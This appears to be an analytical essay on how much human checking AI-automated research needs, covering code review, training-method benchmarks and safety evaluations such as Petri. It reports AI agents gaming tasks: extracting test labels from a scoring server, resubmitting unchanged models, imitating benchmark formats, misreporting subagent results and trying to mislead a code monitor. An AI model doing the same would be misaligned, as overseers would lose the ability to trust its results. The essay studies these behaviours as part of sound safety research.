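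The merge rate and the share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed nearly flat. Developers didn't make an unusual number of bug fixes after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that these measures miss many defects and are weak indicators of how easy the code will be to maintain. At this company, review didn't use up the time saved, partly because people reviewed a smaller share of the code.

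Gains in writing code don't carry over fully to finished software either. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares three generations of AI tools using data on more than 100,000 developers. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%, interactive agents brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But developers released only about 30% more software, according to MIT Sloan. Quartz (2026) reports a 20% increase in releases and a 741% increase in lines of code. App stores gained more new apps, but total usage didn't rise.

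Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula, if both start at 1 and have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), output is

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12A^{-3}+\tfrac12H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

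where *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort. If *H* stays at 1, even unlimited AI effort raises output by only 26%. Review is just one of the human steps, along with deciding what to build and whether it is ready, so these figures don't show how much of the limit comes from checking.

### Passing tests and being acceptable

In March 2026, METR published a comparison of code that passes automatic tests with code that people would accept. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software. Four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. As a baseline, they also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI. They accepted 68% of the human-written patches.

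After adjusting for that baseline, METR found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that passed. Some had poor style or broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on the benchmark was about 50 minutes according to the tests but only eight according to the maintainers. (Tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI has pointed out, and reject correct code.)

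METR gave the models one attempt and no feedback, and doesn't claim that this was the best they could do. Newer models may also do better. Research code doesn't need to meet all of the maintainers' standards, because an untidy script that runs once can still give the right answer. A patch that passes the tests without solving the problem is a bigger concern, because the equivalent in an experiment is a wrong result.

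OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, agents in the company's own AI research worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. At that ratio, a person who only checked would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with unclear outcomes. OpenAI doesn't report how long the interventions took or how often work judged successful later turned out to be wrong.

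Some researchers have largely stopped reading the code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that human review comments per line fell in leading open-source AI projects as the amount of code grew. They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If they can't, work on that piece would stop until they can.

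Auditors would examine only a sample, which keeps the average review time down. But the team in the sycophancy example could explain its experiment clearly and still not know about the leak, unless an auditor happened to ask where the rewordings went.

### Two projects in which the engineering worked

Agents can also write working code for a project that isn't worth publishing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was whether people can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that, without knowing the right answers, warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data.

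For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for model use, a separate computing budget, and web access. It didn't see the original paper. The original papers' lead authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

The agents did all the engineering for the research. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed rented machines that kept crashing, and wrote a script to reproduce every result. The human team only handled logistics, dealt with a bug in the software that connected the model to its tools, extended the deadline, and asked for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

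Yet both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The authors liked the initial hypotheses, which resembled their own early ideas, but thought the agents had chosen their data and experiments badly. In the personality project, the traits seemed hand-picked and one measure may have been circular. In the other, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called this "a huge leap". Checking only whether the code worked as intended would have caught none of these problems.

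The agents also gave up on ideas too early. The one on the personality project planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused. An AI reviewer they could consult never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed those objections among minor complaints, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

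Kirgis and colleagues see signs of a generator–verifier gap here, since the AI reviewer reliably rejected work that the agents couldn't improve. They add that the reviewer might have rejected any paper, and two bad papers can't show whether it would accept a good one. In the cost model, a reviewer that rejects everything is useless because its *s* is zero, even though its *d* is perfect.

The evidence on silent faults was more encouraging, though it excludes any that everyone missed. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught the error each time. The human team read the agents' code and found no significant cheating.

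A second run of the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. It used real data instead of mostly artificial data, but spent its $3,000 in just over two days and produced nothing new. Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

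Each review took days of an expert's time, even though the experts had already spent months on the question. They spent most of those days judging whether the research was sound, so making the code quicker to check would have saved little time. The results might have been better if the original authors had chosen the data and experiments and left only the programming to the agents, but the study didn't test this.

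### When a fault looks like a finding

A flat rate of reverted changes is somewhat reassuring for commercial software, because customers complain when a payment fails or a page won't load. It would be much less reassuring in a research group. The sycophancy script does everything its users ask of it, and the only sign of its fault is a good result, so nobody would revert it.

Researchers tend to look for bugs when a result disappoints them. Suppose 20 of 100 experiments have silent faults, ten that make the result look better and ten that make it look worse. If researchers find 80% of the faults that make results look worse but only 20% of those that make them look better, ten faults remain, and eight of them make the result look better than it should. In alignment research, such faults would make training methods seem more effective, or models seem safer, than they are.

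If other researchers use the method and find that it doesn't work, they can report the problem, as a customer would. This may take months, and they may blame their own setup first.

### The time nobody has measured

Leike's view holds up fairly well for the code itself. Tests and AI reviewers take little human time, and a person can usually confirm a fault once somebody points to the line. Bowkis and colleagues also count writing experiment code as a crisp task, but they expect serious errors in the choices around it, which is where the agents in the NeurIPS experiment went wrong. Carlsmith would probably want more checks like the coin-flip labels, which test by experiment whether the code is sound and work well for faults that somebody can imagine.

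None of the evidence so far gives both the time people spend checking AI-written research code and the share of silent faults they miss. METR's maintainers recorded how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves, but METR didn't publish those results. In January 2026, METR wrote that estimating how much AI speeds up research requires knowing how much time people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand. This has become harder to measure. In February 2026, METR reported that more developers were refusing to take part in its experiments because they didn't want to work without AI, and that it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

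Researchers could avoid part of this problem by timing only the review. They could take experiments whose correct results they know, plant silent faults in half of them, and assign reviewers at random to read the code, run known-answer checks or reimplement the experiment. For each method, they would record the hours spent, the faults caught and the sound experiments wrongly rejected. They should also include faults that AI agents and people made naturally. If a few hours of review caught nearly all the faults that change a conclusion, delegating research code would be worthwhile for most experiments.

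## Training methods: does a better benchmark score show that the method works?

Most new training methods come with a benchmark score, such as how often a model gives sycophantic answers before and after training. Once a benchmark exists, a computer can calculate this score for any method without human help. But before developers use a method on a model that people rely on, they need to know whether the improvement holds for questions nobody optimised for, for larger models and in real use, and whether the training damaged anything else.

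Two Anthropic experiments from 2026 show how much of this an automatic check can establish. Both used AI agents as automated alignment researchers (AARs).

### A strong student with a weak teacher

The $18,000 April experiment studied weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model labels examples and a larger model learns from those labels even though some are wrong. The small model stands in for people, and the larger model stands in for a future AI that knows more than they do. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better.

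Anthropic measured success by the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher's score}}$$

The ceiling is the score the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

The two human researchers reached 0.23 by tuning four methods from earlier work, and the agents then reached 0.97 in five days. The comparison is uneven because the agents worked for a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would work about 112.

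The agents never saw the test labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set more like a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. A held-out test, which a method's producer neither sees nor optimises against, is better evidence. Anthropic therefore tried two of the agents' best methods on mathematics and coding. The better one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the human result. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

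Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models. Wen and colleagues report a gain of half a point, which was not statistically significant. The method needs to extract the model's own preferences, and they suspect they hadn't found a good way to do this. A developer who had relied on the benchmark score would have expected a much larger gain, though a single trial can't show that the method is useless at that scale.

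Anthropic's post says this trial used the agents' "most effective" method, but Wen and colleagues identify the method as one with a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show how the method with a PGR of 0.97 would have done.

### Shortcuts that nobody predicted

The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. In coding, where the student had to predict whether a program was correct, one agent ran the programs and used the results. Other agents grouped the programs by which AI had probably written them and learned which groups' programs tended to be correct.

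Some agents used the scoring server to work out test labels. When a question has two possible answers, an agent can submit its predictions, change its answer to that question and submit again. The score rises if the new answer is right and falls if the old one was. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of.

None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed around ten for hundreds of hours of work. Testing on different data didn't always help. Some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also scored well on questions from a different source or level of difficulty, presumably because the same patterns held there.

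Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, but doesn't say how long this took. Wen and colleagues write that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. They give no figures, but their comparison is the closest either experiment comes to directly measuring the generator–verifier gap.

### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

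In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten alignment failures, one at a time. The failures included deception, sycophancy, privacy violations, jailbreaks (requests worded to bypass a model's safety training) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours, training small open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

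Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, a computer calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If a method fails to improve one of the benchmarks at all, its overall score is zero.

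Each attempt went through the same steps:

1. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it. The harness (the software that ran the agents) froze the paper before training, so the agent couldn't change its account of the method to suit the result.
2. One AI monitor read the code to make sure that the method didn't use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. Another made sure that the code matched the paper.
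3. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate program scored the trained model and tested its general knowledge, school mathematics and ability to follow instructions. It disqualified the method if any of these had clearly got worse.
5. The agents posted the results where all five could see them.

When the search ended, Chen and colleagues picked the leading method for each failure that did best on a held-out benchmark, which tested the same failure in a different setting. For prompt injection, for example, the hidden instructions appeared in the output of tools the model was using. They also applied the chosen method to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and ran conversations with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents situations that might provoke the failure and another scores the behaviour.

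Anthropic reports that the chosen methods closed 26% to 96% of the safety gap on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The chosen methods kept their gains on the larger models and did better than no training in almost every set of Petri conversations. These additional results are much stronger evidence than a benchmark score alone, especially the Petri results, because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods.

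### How the agents compared with people

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the researchers had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150 an hour. At those prices, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. But the $4 excludes the cost of graphics processors, so it isn't comparable with the $22 an hour in the April experiment.

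Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between the agents and the researchers, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. An agent whose method made the model worse at mathematics could fix it on the next attempt, while a researcher whose idea had the same fault scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards because the top score usually reflects luck as well as the method's quality.

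In Anthropic's most striking comparison, agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. The 85% is the average of the agents' final results over several runs, while the 20% is the average of six researchers' proposals. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, which used much the same idea. Both trained the model to keep giving its own honest answers under pressure.

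Chen and colleagues made their claims about the experiment more cautious between versions of the paper. They first called it *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure. In the first version, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the later version, they refer to benchmarks and evaluations that people specify in advance, which makes it clearer that human judgement went into choosing them.

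### What a higher score is worth

The later version's appendices show that a better score on a single benchmark is poor evidence that a method works. In one test, agents tried to improve only one of the prompt-injection benchmarks. Their winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−12%).

Chen and colleagues repeated this with jailbreaks, giving each of three eight-agent teams a different benchmark. Every team raised its own score, but the average change on benchmarks it hadn't seen was close to zero. With three to five benchmarks, the methods carried over to new tests. Adding a benchmark takes some human work at the start but none for each new method, so it seems well worth doing.

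A higher score doesn't always mean a safer model, even with several benchmarks. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on methods with different leaderboard rankings. Petri's scores range from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Tenth percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
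| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmarks distinguished poor methods from decent ones well but were little help in identifying the best of the decent ones. On deception, the worst method made the model more deceptive than no training did, despite a slightly positive benchmark score. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods for each of two failures are too few to show whether the gains level off. Small models may also have a limit to how safe they can become. If the pattern holds, though, a developer could stop searching for better methods much earlier and spend the money on better tests.

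The capability check has a similar weakness. It rejects a method only when the 95% confidence intervals before and after training don't overlap. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a score has to drop by about 11 to 13 points for that to happen. For all ten failures, the chosen method lowered the model's instruction-following score, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain drops in all ten. For prompt injection, this loss might explain some of the improvement, because a model that ignores more instructions will probably ignore more of the hidden ones.

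Something similar happened in two week-long runs on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, where agents worked on ten safety problems together. A model can easily look safer by refusing more requests, so Chen and colleagues had added a check for models that refuse harmless ones. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring attempt scored 48 but failed this check. The eventual winner scored 22 and passed with no margin. It seems that long searches tend to end with attempts that do as much harm as the check allows, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal.

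### Where the human time went

Nearly all the human checking in the August experiment happened once per benchmark, before it was accepted. Someone read roughly 25 of the benchmark's examples and 25 model responses to check whether the labels were correct, whether the test provoked the intended behaviour, and whether it differed enough from the other benchmarks for the same failure. The paper doesn't report how many hours this took.

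For ten failures with four to six benchmarks each, counting the held-out ones, someone would have to read 2,000 to 3,000 items across 40 to 60 benchmarks. At two minutes an item, that would take roughly 67 to 100 hours, or less than four minutes for each of the 1,601 methods. But developers would only consider using the ten winners, and dividing the time among those gives seven to ten hours each. Both figures are low for research that might otherwise take weeks, although they leave out the benchmarks that failed inspection and all the work of building the harness.

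| Check | Human time | When people pay it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and inspecting benchmarks | About 50 items to read per benchmark | Once, then again as models outgrow the benchmark | Whatever the sample doesn't contain |
| Building the scoring system and hiding the test data | No figure | Once, plus repairs after each new shortcut | Shortcuts nobody has thought of |
| Scoring each method and testing capabilities | Almost none | Never, apart from computing | Small losses and untested abilities |
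| AI monitors for code and cheating | Almost none | Mostly when setting them up | Tricks the monitor doesn't recognise |
| Testing the winners on larger models and with Petri | No figure | For each method that developers might use | Problems that appear only in long tasks or real use |

Some of this setup work will have to be repeated. Chen and colleagues say that benchmarks need new work for each model as the tasks become too easy. The August precautions also address tricks that agents used in April. For example, agents in August submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could no longer find labels by changing one answer at a time.

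After each run, AI monitors read the agents' full records and found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 attempts, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. Some attempts involved more than one of these. None of the 39 became a winning method.

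These monitors replaced a lot of human reading, but nobody knows how much cheating they missed. Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspicious case, and the research agents ran on the same model, so the monitor may have shared their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because the agents still tended to reveal their cheating in their written reasoning. People could measure how much the monitors miss with little effort by planting known tricks in some of the records.

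### The cost of finding out later

The check that takes the most work per method may come after all of these, when developers try a winning method on a model they intend to release. Suppose, with invented figures, that each trial takes 100 hours of skilled work. If a person needs 80 hours to develop a method and half of these methods work in the trial, each success takes 360 hours, including the time spent on failures. If agents need only ten hours of human time per method but just a quarter of their methods work, each success takes 440 hours.

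Delegation would lose time here even though the agents' methods took an eighth of the human effort to develop. If a third of their methods worked, each success would take 330 hours and delegation would save a little time. Whether delegation saves time therefore depends heavily on how often methods with good scores work on the real model, and there is very little evidence about that. The April experiment tested one method on a production model and found no clear gain.

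Anthropic reported a more encouraging result in August, on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. But the agent had been trying to improve its Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Chen and colleagues also say that the result doesn't apply to alignment overall, because they worked on only ten failures and measured only those. If the normal training also prevents unmeasured problems, the comparison makes that training look less efficient than it is.

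### What the checks leave open

Developers usually train a model further after fixing a problem, for example by rewarding it for finishing coding tasks. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements last through such training. A model might learn to be honest under pressure, then learn from the later rewards to claim success when it has failed. The original benchmark score wouldn't reflect this change because it was measured before the later training.

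The capability tests covered only college-level knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following, so the chosen methods could have made a model worse at translation, medical advice or long programming tasks without anyone noticing. In the main experiment, a fix for one failure could also have made another worse, since the agents saw scores for only one at a time. The week-long runs are reassuring on this point, because ten problems were scored together and significant trade-offs between them were rare.

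Rare failures are much harder to rule out. The week-long runs scored each attempt on 548 conversations. By the rule Lijo gives for error rates, 548 conversations without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate in such conversations is below about 0.5%. At that rate, a model with millions of users could still fail thousands of times a day. Conversations designed to provoke failures should produce them more often than ordinary use does, but only the kinds somebody thought to look for.

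Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or seemed too minor in earlier models to need one. Others may appear only when an agent works for days. Agents can try hundreds of ideas when each test is a thirty-minute training run or a short conversation, but each test of a long task could take days and cost far more. Chen and colleagues worry that such slow, expensive tests could slow alignment research while capabilities research continues to get quick feedback.

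### What each view can claim

Leike co-wrote the April study, and the August results support his view well for failures that people can already measure. After people did a limited amount of work on the benchmarks, a computer could compare more methods than any team could read. The results carried over to new tests more often than a sceptic might have expected.

Bowkis and colleagues can accept nearly all of this, because their warning is mainly about tasks that are hard to supervise, and Chen and colleagues say their findings may not extend to such tasks. The disagreement begins when someone uses the improved scores to argue that the next model is safe, because methods that pass the same kinds of test may all fail in the same kind of situation.

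This is mostly the "number-go-up" work that Carlsmith expects to be among the easiest to automate, and his proposal to use checkable research to improve other checks also applies here. The comparison between leaderboard places and Petri scores is a small example, since it tests how well a check that takes few resources predicts the result of one that takes more. Running it on 40 methods per failure instead of four would show whether people can trust a leaderboard's top places.

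The experiment most likely to decide between the views would follow methods through the rest of a model's training. Researchers could take 20 methods for each of three failures, including human ideas and methods from the middle of the leaderboard, and apply them to a model close to production size. They would then train each copy further on unrelated tasks and test it in situations written by people who hadn't seen the benchmarks. They would also record how many hours each stage takes.

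If the methods kept their ranking and most of their gains, a benchmark score would be good enough for routine use, as Leike's view suggests. If most of the gains disappeared, or the best methods did no better than average ones, developers would need an expensive trial of every method, and agents would save much less time. A mixed result would support Carlsmith's view, especially if the gains lasted for failures that are easy to see in a transcript, such as answering a harmful request, but not for deception, which a judge can't identify without knowing what the model believes.

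## Evaluations: who checks that a safety test measures what it claims?

The agents in Anthropic's August experiment tried to improve scores on benchmarks that people had chosen and inspected. AI can now write such benchmarks too, often in minutes, because an evaluation is largely text that describes situations and how to score what the model does in them. Checking whether the score measures what its name suggests takes much longer.

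*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark's construct validity as the degree to which its score is evidence for claims about the thing people want to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Deception by an AI can't be observed directly either, because it depends on what the model believes as well as on what it writes.

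### A test for deception

Suppose a team asks an AI to write a test of whether a model lies to users about its work, and an hour later has 1,000 scenarios. In each one, the model runs checks on a company's accounts, but one check fails because a file is missing. The user then asks whether everything passed, and a "yes" counts as deception.

The team should first check how many kinds of deception the test covers. This test omits deception by leaving something out, by saying something true but misleading, and by keeping up a false story for days. Anyone who lists the kinds of deception will see the gap quickly, though experts may disagree about what belongs on the list.

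The test should also agree with other measures of deception. The team can run several deception tests on a dozen models and compare the rankings, which takes mostly compute. But tests can agree because they share a flaw, especially if the same AI wrote all of them.

A good deception score shouldn't depend on unrelated traits, but the score in this example depends on how carefully a model reads. The message about the missing file is in the middle of a long log, so a model that skims the log will miss it and say "yes" in good faith. Suppose model A says "yes" in 30% of scenarios. The team separately asks it which file was missing and finds that it didn't know in 25% of scenarios, so it lied in at most 5%. Model B reads logs carefully, always knows about the file, and says "yes" in 10% of scenarios. Model B therefore lies at least twice as often as model A, even though the test rates it three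 times as honest.

Lastly, the score should predict what models do outside the test. If a model lies in one real conversation in 1,000, people would have to read about 30,000 conversations to find 30 lies. At two minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours. The team would probably have an AI pick out the suspicious conversations, and would then need to know how many lies the AI missed.

| What the team checks | How | Human time (hours, invented) |
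|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the concept | List the kinds of deception and compare the scenarios with the list | 10 |
| Agreement with other measures | Run other deception tests on the same models | 10 |
| Independence from other traits | Ask the models what they knew, and change one feature of the scenarios at a time | 30 |
| Prediction of behaviour elsewhere | Read conversations from real use | 1,000 |

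Even without the last row, the checks take 50 hours for a test that an AI wrote in one hour. This fixed amount of time is reasonable for a widely used benchmark but too much for a test that a team writes to investigate one odd transcript, and AI makes it easy to write many such tests.

Few benchmark makers run all of these checks. Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and benchmarks for alignment often had this problem. Only 53% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and in some cases that evidence was only a suggestion that the benchmark's design captured users' intentions better. About 35% compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates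 of uncertainty to compare models. Language models wrote at least some of the questions in 31% of the benchmarks.

The review was itself hard to check, because experts don't fully agree on whether a benchmark paper followed good practice. Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### What 60 clean items can show

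A busy team will probably read a random sample of the scenarios instead. By Lijo's rule for error rates, if the team finds no faults in 60 scenarios, the fault rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence. (If 5% were faulty, the chance of finding no faults in 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%.) Reading 60 scenarios at two minutes each takes two hours. In Anthropic's August experiment, somebody read 25 examples per benchmark, which would give a limit of about 12% if none were faulty.

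The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every fault and that faults belong to individual items, like a wrong label or a scenario that makes no sense. A reader who spots half the faults can show only that the fault rate is below about 10%.

All 1,000 scenarios have the same problem with the log. The reader checks 60 and accepts them all, because each looks right on its own, with the file missing and "yes" false. If the reader has a one-in-five chance of considering honest mistakes at all, reading 600 scenarios would still leave that chance at about one in five.

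Adding readers would help more than enlarging the sample. Five people who each read 12 scenarios spend the same two hours in total. If each has an independent one-in-five chance of thinking of the problem, the chance that at least one does is 67%, though it will be lower if they tend to miss the same things.

Flaws shared across items are probably more common in AI-written tests, because one model writes every item from the same instructions. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine a file named scheming_test.py, which would reveal to the model being tested that every item is part of a test.

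### Tests that AI writes and marks

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic had language models write large sets of questions about other models' opinions and goals, and paid people to check samples. The questions were fixed and most had two possible answers, whereas newer tools produce whole conversations.

To use Petri, which Anthropic also used to check the winning methods in its August experiment, a researcher writes a short instruction. It might describe a hospital administrator who asks for help with a patient, along with files that reveal a plan to shut down any AI that recommends expensive treatments. An "auditor" model then plays the user and simulates the tools, and a "judge" model scores the conversation on 36 traits, such as deception of users. According to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), one evaluation took more than an afternoon to build by hand and about 15 minutes to rebuild with the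 tool. But the researchers had already worked out what to test and how when they built it by hand, so the tool probably saves less time on a new idea.

Petri is now an important part of how Anthropic decides whether its models are safe. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some of Petri's early tests were faulty because their results depended on things they were not meant to measure. In one set of scenarios, models working inside a fictional company found evidence of wrongdoing, and the researchers counted how often they reported it to outsiders. The researchers then made the secret harmless, so that the company was quietly dumping clean water into the ocean. Models still sometimes reported it, though less often, so the original score partly reflected how strongly a model reacts to a story that sounds like a scandal. In other runs, the auditor asked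 leading questions such as "Are there any authorities that should know?", so the test measured whether the model takes hints rather than what it would do by itself.

Researchers found these problems by reading transcripts and running comparisons, and the 15 minutes does not include that work. Anthropic says Petri is no substitute for careful human review.

The judge is also imperfect. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. As a judge, GPT-5 tended to rate OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did, but it agreed more closely with those judges on other companies' models.

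*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for measuring how often a model shows a particular behaviour. A researcher describes the behaviour, and AI writes the scenarios, runs them and scores the results. The team produced benchmarks for four behaviours, including sabotage and encouraging users' delusions, in a few days, and ran them on 16 models. They also tested the tool in three ways that other teams could copy.

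They labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several AI judges. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, though with only 40 transcripts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. This shows that people and the judge mostly agree about what happened in a transcript, but not that the scenario was a good test. In the missing-file example, people and AI judges would agree almost perfectly that "yes" was false, but the score still wouldn't separate lying from careless reading.

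Gupta and colleagues also gave ordinary models secret instructions to behave oddly, for instance by flattering users or becoming more and more cheerful. For nine of the ten behaviours, the tool's scores clearly separated the instructed model from the normal one. The exception was self-promotion, where the team read the transcripts and found that the normal model promoted itself just as much. This is a useful check with a known answer, like the coin-flip labels for research code, and researchers can run it on any new test with little effort. But a model told to flatter people is probably easier to catch than one that picked up a subtler habit in training.

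Finally, they changed the tool's settings to see whether the models' ranking held. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.66 when the number of example transcripts changed, but only 0.38 when the evaluating model did more or less reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in its own favour under nearly every setting, so that result seems reliable, but the order of the other models doesn't.

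The score also depends on which AI runs the conversations. When GPT-5 ran them, the model that was supposed to become more cheerful scored only about one point above the normal model, compared with about six points when other AIs did. A reassuring score may therefore mean only that the AI running the conversations wasn't good at bringing out the behaviour.

### What audits cost and what they find

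Audits of well-known capability benchmarks give the best evidence of how much work it takes to find faulty items. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original SWE-bench had too many bad problems. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 made it into the new benchmark. OpenAI doesn't say how long the reviews took, but at half an hour each they would have taken about 2,500 hours.

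SWE-bench Verified still contained many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. The auditors had picked the most suspicious part of the benchmark, so 59.4% isn't the fault rate for the whole benchmark, but those 82 problems alone are 16% of its 500.

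One problem asked for a feature without saying what to name the function, but the hidden tests would only run if a function called get_annotation existed. Correct solutions that used another name failed. A reviewer who had the original solution could easily miss this, because that solution passes. The auditors knew where to look because a strong model had repeatedly failed, but the first reviewers had no way of knowing.

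OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and answers in training. GPT-5.2, for example, had learned from the software's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the problem didn't mention. Reading the problem more carefully can't reveal this kind of fault, because it comes from the model's training.

In the same post, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken. An AI filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one, for a total of 1,430 reviews. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, while AI agents working with a researcher found 200. The largest difference was in tests that check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most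 often chose this as the main fault, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The agents seem to have been better at spotting something wrong than at spotting something missing, as Litvak's AI reviewers were. Engineers didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so there may be more faults.

The scores should have raised suspicion earlier. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks and failed about 144. Even if all of those failures were among the 200 tasks that the agents called broken, the models must have passed the other 56. Some of those passes probably came from tests that checked too little, and others from remembered answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

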